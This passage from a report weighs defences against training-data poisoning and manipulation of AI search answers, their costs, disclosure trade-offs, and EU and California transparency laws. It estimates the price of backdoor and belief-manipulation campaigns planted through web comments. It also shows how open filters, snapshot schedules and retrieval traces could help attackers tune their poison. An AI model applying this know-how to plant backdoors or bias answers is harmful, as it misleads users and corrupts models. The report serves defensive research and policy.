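- An AI search service should add a label when a source it relies on shows a clear commercial connection, such as a link that earns the writer a commission or a tag that marks sponsored content.
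- Regulators should extend the disclosure rules of the US Federal Trade Commission to AI answers.
- Services should demote sources that promote products without disclosing it, as search engines do with spam.
- Users should be able to see why the service chose its sources and ask for an answer based on others.

Labels that appear too often can make people distrust accurate pages or stop noticing the labels. Wen and colleagues therefore want services to label only clear cases and to test different wordings on users first.

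This caution means the label would fall mostly on honest sellers, because they provide most of the clear signals. Someone who pays for 13 posts from established accounts would avoid it by leaving out the sponsorship tag. Wen and colleagues observe that firms that hide their motives can do better than firms that advertise openly, and these labels could widen the gap. The proposal works only if services also find and demote hidden promotion, which is much harder because ordinary press campaigns can look the same.

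Wen and colleagues' suggestion for audits is more practical. An outsider can ask several AI services a fixed set of questions every day for two weeks, then weekly, and record which brands and sources appear. They estimate that this would cost $50 to $300. An auditor should ask each question in several ways, because small wording changes can change the sources. In their test of 30 questions, the Gemini models cited a different set of websites after every paraphrase.

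For about what a GEO vendor charges to promote one product for a month, a consumer group could audit whether vendors really get ordinary products into eight answers out of ten. The audit wouldn't prevent anything by itself, but a search service could use the result to decide how much to spend on defences.

### Which defences come first, and who pays

The table ranks the measures by the strength of the evidence for them, not by their value. A measure near the bottom may turn out to be excellent value once somebody tests it.

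| Measure | Effect | Main cost | Who pays | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image hashes | Exclude every swapped image, if users check | 62% of surviving images in one old dataset | Dataset makers and users | Follows from the design, with data loss measured once |
| Retrained ranking | Success of GEO falls from 45% to 10% in one model | Honest pages in a similar style | AI search services | Laboratory test without adaptive attackers |
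| Rewriting | Removes about 99% of gibberish but a third of brand claims | Computing | Model developers | Measured on text, without training models |
| Screening fine-tuning data | Catches standard backdoors, misses subtle bias | 4% to 8% of clean examples | Model developers | Measured on several datasets |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | Removes most brand bias, but not every backdoor | Nothing extra | Model developers | Conflicting results from small models |
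| Delayed Wikipedia snapshots | A fifth as much vandalism gets through | A day's delay | Wikimedia | Calculated from past edits |
| Backdoor removal | Unclear for language models | 0.13 to 5.70 points of accuracy for most methods | Model developers | Image classifiers only |
| Pressure on platforms | Raises the price of a useful post | Moderation and lost honest posts | Platforms | Comparison with banks |
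| Separate treatment of comments | Nearly closes one route | Useful comments | Model developers | Proposal |
| Corroboration and warnings | Help most in data voids | Needless doubt about true answers | AI search services | Inferred from attackers' prices |
| Commercial labels | Reveal openly marked promotion | Distrust of honest sellers | AI search services | Proposal |

Developers should start with measures they already pay for, such as rewriting and fine-tuning, because any protection these give is nearly free. They should retrain the ranking program next, since this acts on the route that sellers prefer, and the company that pays for it also keeps most of the benefit, in better answers. Measures at Wikimedia, on websites and on platforms are the hardest to fund because most of the gain would go to people other than those doing the work.

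Most of the numbers the formula requires are missing. The only published dollar figure for any of these measures is $50 to $300 for an audit. No one has published a price for running a better ranking program on billions of questions, for the moderators' time, or for the accuracy a language model loses when somebody removes a backdoor. The largest gap is the expected loss, without which no one can say whether a ratio is above or below 1.

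Some of these figures would be cheap to obtain. To measure how much dropping comments harms a model, researchers could compare two models trained on the same corpus, one with comments and one without. The largest model that Graf and colleagues trained took about nine hours on four machines, so two models of that size would need about 72 machine-hours. At a hypothetical $25 per machine-hour, that would cost about $1,800.

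## How openness about the pipeline changes the costs

Publishing a filter or a list of sources costs a developer almost nothing, but it can change how much attackers and defenders have to spend. Security researchers have argued about this trade-off for more than a century, mostly over ciphers and software. Their arguments apply only partly to training data, because developers can't patch a poisoned model the way they patch a program.

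### Kerckhoffs and the secret key

In 1883, the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs published six principles for military ciphers. One was that a cipher system must stay secure even if an enemy steals it. All the security should come from the key, a small secret that the users can change easily.

A data pipeline has no obvious equivalent of a cryptographic key. Once an attacker knows a corpus's filtering rules, the developer has no other secret to keep out poisoned data that satisfies them. A developer can replace a filter whose rules have leaked, but this takes far more work than changing a key.

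Some defences could still rely on a secret. For example, Carlini and colleagues propose copying Wikipedia's articles in random order. Wikimedia could publish the method and hide only the order until the copy was complete, so an attacker who understood the method still wouldn't know when to edit a particular article. A developer could also announce that it inspects a random sample of new comments, without saying which ones, and publish the sample later so that outsiders could check it.

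### Anderson's equivalence theorem

Anderson, in *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)*, argues that openness helps attackers and defenders equally under certain conditions. The argument starts from a model of how software improves with testing. If bug *i* has failure rate *E<sub>i</sub>*, the chance that it survives *t* random tests is *e*<sup>−*E<sub>i</sub>t*</sup>. In a large program that people have tested for a long time, the chance that the next test finds a security failure is roughly

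$$E \approx \frac{K}{t}$$

where *K* depends on the original quality of the code.

Now suppose that the code is closed, which makes every bug *λ* times harder to find. Defenders who test for a time *t* achieve only as much as they would have in *t*/*λ* with the code in front of them. But each of the attacker's tests is also *λ* times less effective, so the two effects cancel:

$$E_{\text{closed}} \approx \frac{1}{\lambda}\cdot\frac{K}{t/\lambda} = \frac{K}{t}$$

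For example, suppose *K* is 1 and defenders have tested an open program for 10,000 hours. An attacker then needs about 10,000 hours to find a bug. If the program is closed and *λ* is 5, 10,000 hours of testing remove only the bugs that 2,000 hours would remove from an open one. An attacker with the code could then find a remaining bug in about 2,000 hours, while one without it would still need about 10,000.

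The theorem assumes that there are many independent bugs, that people find them at random, and that somebody fixes each one immediately. Anderson wanted to draw attention to the cases where these assumptions fail. Several of the assumptions fail in a data pipeline, where the equivalent of a bug is a gap that lets poison through.

A developer who discovers a gap in the pipeline can close it before the next training run, but the current model has already trained on whatever got through. Finding a gap therefore helps the defender less than finding a software bug does.

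Keeping a corpus secret also slows only the attacker, so *λ* no longer cancels. Anderson points out that a software company's own testers can read the code, but tens of thousands of outside testers who can't read it soon do far more of the testing. A closed corpus has no outside testers, and the developer's staff can see all of it while the attacker can see none. This favours secrecy, provided that the staff look for poison.

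But openness guarantees only that people can look. Anderson imagines a program with a million bugs, each of which takes a billion hours to find on average. An attacker who can use any of them needs about 1,000 hours to find one. A defender who searches for a million hours has about a 0.1% chance of finding the same bug. The stove seller has a similar advantage because he can use any of millions of pages, while volunteers inspecting an open corpus would have to find the ones he chose.

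Different pipelines can also share gaps. Dolma 3 and DCLM use the same program to extract text, so a flaw found in it can help an attacker against both, and fixing it can protect both. Anderson gives a warning from banking. The processors that protect cash-machine PINs had attracted little outside attention for most of their 20 years. After researchers published the first attacks in late 2000, more attacks soon followed, and the technology became largely ineffective.

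### Swire's covered pit

*What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* (Swire, 2001) compares a secret defence to a pit covered with leaves. The first trespasser falls in, but his friends see where he fell and walk around it. Secrecy therefore works best against a first attack. It also works when attackers learn little from each attempt or can't share what they learn. Most computer systems face the opposite conditions. For instance, the US military reported more than 10,000 attacks a month on its systems, and attackers could exchange tips online.

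An attacker who poisons a closed pretraining corpus learns almost nothing from a failed attempt, so each attack is close to a first attack. A seller who comments on Maya's page has to wait months for the next model to see whether it recommends Tarnwick. If it doesn't, he can't tell whether the crawler missed his comment, a filter removed it or the dose was too small.

In AI search, an attacker can publish an article about stoves, ask about stoves an hour later, and see whether the answer cites it. If it doesn't, he can change the article and ask again. Secret ranking rules are a weak defence against someone who can experiment this easily. Open filters make pretraining more like this, because he can test text on his own computer as often as he likes before posting it.

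Swire makes an exception for surveillance. Attackers don't discover a hidden camera when it records them, as they would a pit when they fall into it, so the camera remains useful after many attacks. A program that looks for bursts of similar comments could remain useful in the same way if the developer quietly discarded the comments it flagged. Publishing the program would let attackers test their comments against it before posting them.

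Swire (2004), in *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, later reduced the problem to two questions, which give four kinds of case:

| | Disclosure helps defenders little | Disclosure helps defenders a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Helps attackers little** | Public domain | Open source |
| **Helps attackers a lot** | Military secrets | Information sharing |

Deciding where a given fact belongs is difficult. In a reply to the security writer Shostack, Swire agreed that it is often hard to estimate how much attackers learn from an attack.

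### What each part of the pipeline gives away

Developers can publish some parts of a pipeline and withhold others, and the balance differs from part to part:

| Part | What an attacker saves | What a defender or auditor gains |
|---|---|---|
| Source list | Guessing which sites to target | A list of domains to check for expiry or propaganda |
| Crawl and snapshot schedule | Keeping poison online until the crawler arrives | Knowing when to moderate most carefully |
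| Filter code | Placements on pages that would fail | Measuring inclusion and repairing gaps |
| The data | Months of not knowing whether a placement got in | Searching for poison and tracing it to its source |
| Weights | Some of the cost of testing poison | Testing the model without the developer's permission |
| Retrieval traces | Guessing what the service searches for | Seeing which pages the service read |

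The attacker in Carlini and colleagues' study needs only the dataset's published list of addresses to know which expired domains to buy. But the makers of a dataset of links can't hide the links from people who have to download the images, so the makers are better off publishing hashes too.

Carlini and colleagues used Wikipedia's documented copying order to predict, to the minute, when the snapshot program would reach an article. Wikimedia would lose little by keeping the exact order secret until the snapshot was finished. Volunteers could use the order to watch articles more closely, but they already undo most vandalism quickly.

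Graf and colleagues warn that attackers could use open filters to improve their poisoned data. Their own research also depended on those filters, because they could measure inclusion only in a pipeline whose code they could run.

Rewording comments with feedback from the filters produced no significant gain. One comment claimed that gravity does not exist in Australia. The page containing it scored about 300 times the quality threshold, so better wording could hardly have helped.

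An attacker who used the filters to choose pages instead might save much more. In the limiting case, every page he chose would pass, and he would lose only the 28% of comments that text extraction removes. At five cents per comment, the earlier budgets would change as follows:

| Campaign | Pages chosen blindly | Only pages that pass |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoor, 250 comments included | 6,300 comments, $315 | 350 comments, $17 |
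| Belief manipulation, 52 billion tokens | 260,000 comments, $13,000 | 14,300 comments, $715 |
| Belief manipulation, same share of 15 trillion tokens | 76 million comments, $3.8 million | 4.2 million comments, $209,000 |

These savings are an upper limit, and nobody has tested how close a real attacker could get. Pages change between crawls, and many pages that pass will have spam protection. The largest campaign would also need slightly more suitable pages than the roughly four million in a monthly crawl.

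The saving matters most for the largest campaign, which an ordinary company could then afford, and least for the cheapest attack, since nearly any saboteur can afford $315.

Keeping filters secret doesn't fully protect a developer, because an attacker can practise on open filters that may resemble them. This practice helps more when the resemblance is closer, and would be useless if the two pipelines differed as much as those of C4 and DCLM.

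**Data and weights.** An attacker can search open data to see whether his text got in. He can count his surviving comments, calculate their probability of inclusion and plan his next campaign accordingly. Open data also helps defenders, and it allowed both DFRLab and Waight and colleagues to search for state propaganda. Closing the corpus doesn't hide all of its contents, because a model may complete phrases it memorised from the data.

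Auditors can still use a published corpus years after a model has trained on it, when attackers can no longer use it to change that model. If somebody discovers a backdoor in 2028, researchers can search the 2026 data for the trigger and find out where it came from.

With open weights, an attacker can fine-tune a copy and see which poison works. Companies that sell fine-tuning allow similar tests on closed models, so keeping weights secret hinders attackers less than it seems to. Open weights also let defenders search the model for backdoors and repair their own copies. But nobody can recall copies that other people have downloaded, so a poisoned open model may stay in use long after its developer has replaced it.

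**Retrieval traces.** A retrieval trace records what an AI search service searched for and read before it answered. Guerra and colleagues found that ChatGPT's interface revealed detailed internal search queries and reported this to OpenAI because somebody could misuse the information.

One of their side experiments suggests how much such information might be worth. When they added two phrases from the planted page to a neutral question, the success rate across the three services rose from 31% to 39%. An attacker who knew the service's searches could instead word the page more like those searches. If that raised the success rate as much, each changed answer would cost him about a fifth less. The comparison is rough because the experiment changed the question rather than the page.

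Traces would be more useful to an auditor. Chinese regulators struggle to prove that a GEO vendor's article changed an answer, and a trace would at least show whether the service had read the article. A service could give traces to regulators and approved researchers without making them public.

The services disclose little about how they select sources, but Liu and colleagues worked out from outside which websites the services prefer. Publishing a list of those websites would save an attacker only the price of an audit, which Wen and colleagues estimate at a few hundred dollars at most, and would save every honest auditor the same amount.

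### What the law requires developers to publish

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) calls its template for these summaries a "common minimal baseline". According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a summary must list all large public datasets, name the developer's crawlers, describe what they scraped and give the period of collection. Bertuzzi (2025) reports in *AI companies get new EU template to disclose content used for training* that developers must also give details of the top 10% of domains by amount of content scraped.

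The duty has applied to new models since August 2025, and models on the market before then have until August 2027. The Commission gained the power to enforce it in August 2026. When enforcement began, AIAL had assessed 39 summaries and counted 20 still missing.

California's Assembly Bill 2013 took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires developers to describe the sources of their training data, when they collected it, whether they are still collecting it, and whether it contains copyrighted material or personal information, according to Tech Newsday's *Judge rejects xAI bid to block California AI training data transparency law* (2026).

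Elon Musk's company xAI sued to stop the law just before it took effect. xAI called training datasets trade secrets that are "valuable precisely because they are not public" in its complaint, quoted in Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). In early March 2026, a federal judge refused to block the law while the case continued. MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026) quotes him as writing that xAI had shown "a distinct possibility of prevailing", which falls short of the likelihood of success that an injunction requires. The law firm Jones Walker stresses that he did not rule the law constitutional.

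xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court. In July, the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University, filed a brief there in support of disclosure, as the Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) records. The law remained in force during the appeal.

Neither law helps a poisoner much. The European list covers only the largest sources, so it would probably leave out Maya's website. The names of the main crawlers are already public. The seller can use a collection period mostly to see which deadline he has missed, though he might also guess the next one from it.

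The laws don't help much in finding poison either. Neither requires a developer to release its data or filter code, and an auditor can't find a trigger phrase by reading a description of the data. The European list could show whether a known propaganda site was among a developer's largest sources, but not whether 250 bad documents were scattered across small ones. The Commission presents the template mainly as a way for copyright holders to learn whether a developer used their work.

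xAI's objection is also about competition, not poisoning. Swire (2006), in *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons*, treats the two as largely independent questions. A dataset can be commercially valuable because it is secret and still be no safer from attackers.

### Openness, secrecy and delay

Openness is most useful where defenders would otherwise do nothing. In Anderson's experience, security vendors preferred to keep quiet about flaws and often fixed them only when publicity forced them to. One company spent the whole grace period before publication arguing about which department was to blame. Carlini and colleagues got a better response when they asked dataset makers to publish hashes. Open filters also let small developers use and improve defences that they couldn't afford to build. These benefits depend on somebody doing the work, and people who read an open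 corpus have the same incentive to free ride as everyone else in the pipeline.

The case for secrecy is strongest in pretraining, where attackers get little feedback and developers can't patch the result. Evidence from software also shows that attackers use what they read. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* finds that full disclosure of flaws, compared with limited disclosure, made attacks spread faster and reach more targets, and raised the risk of a first attack after the report. Anderson also discusses security researcher Eric Rescorla's argument that if a program has very many unrelated flaws, repairing one hardly makes it safer, while announcing it makes every unrepaired copy easy to attack. Announcing a flaw in pretraining exposes already trained models in the same way, because they stay unrepaired.

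Even imperfect secrecy can be useful. The security experts Swire interviewed said that knowledge of new attacks often spreads surprisingly slowly. Many attackers follow somebody else's script and give up if one step fails. A secret filter might stop them, but a government might get past it by hiring experts or bribing an employee.

Delaying disclosure can preserve some of the benefits of openness while avoiding some of the harm. A developer could publish its sources and data after the crawl has closed and training has finished. Attackers could no longer influence that model, although they could learn from the data for their next attempt. The developer could show its surveillance programs only to outside auditors and never publish them. Someone would have to choose those auditors, though, and a developer might prefer less thorough ones.

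Delayed disclosure of a flaw works when one organisation can repair it. For example, OpenAI can hide its search queries, and the maker of a dataset can add hashes. Delayed disclosure works less well for comment sections, because no single organisation controls them and most could still be unchanged when the grace period ends.

On this evidence, developers should keep upcoming timetables and surveillance programs secret, and publish data once a model has finished training if copyright and privacy law allow it. Whether to publish filter code is the hardest question. Publishing it could reduce the number of placements an attacker needs by up to 95%, or by very little, but outsiders can't measure inclusion without it.

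### Measuring the attacker's gain

Anderson suggests studying programs that have split into an open and a closed version. Researchers could do the same with a data pipeline by taking an open corpus, making a second version with different filters, and keeping those filters secret. Teams of attackers would then try to get harmless marked comments into both versions, working only on saved copies of web pages so that nobody spammed a real site.

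Each team would have the same budget. Some would receive nothing, some the source list, some the filter code, and some the finished data from an earlier round. Teams of defenders would receive the same materials and search for the marked comments. Two ratios would summarise the results:

$$A = \frac{\text{attackers' cost per comment included, closed}}{\text{attackers' cost per comment included, open}}$$

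$$D = \frac{\text{defenders' cost per comment found, closed}}{\text{defenders' cost per comment found, open}}$$

In Anderson's ideal world, *A* and *D* would be equal. If *A* were larger than *D*, openness would help attackers more than defenders. In the limiting case, where every chosen page passes, *A* is about 18. Some of the defenders' teams should have a developer's inside access, because a closed developer can always read its own data.

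In Graf and colleagues' simulation, about 4% of comments placed on ordinary pages got through extraction and filtering. Detecting a rise to 6% by the usual statistical standards would require about 1,900 comments in each group, and more if comments from the same team tended to succeed or fail together. The teams should compete for prizes, since Anderson notes that hostile testers find far more flaws than evaluators paid by the vendor. Graf and colleagues have released their simulation code, which already does most of what the attackers' half of the experiment needs.
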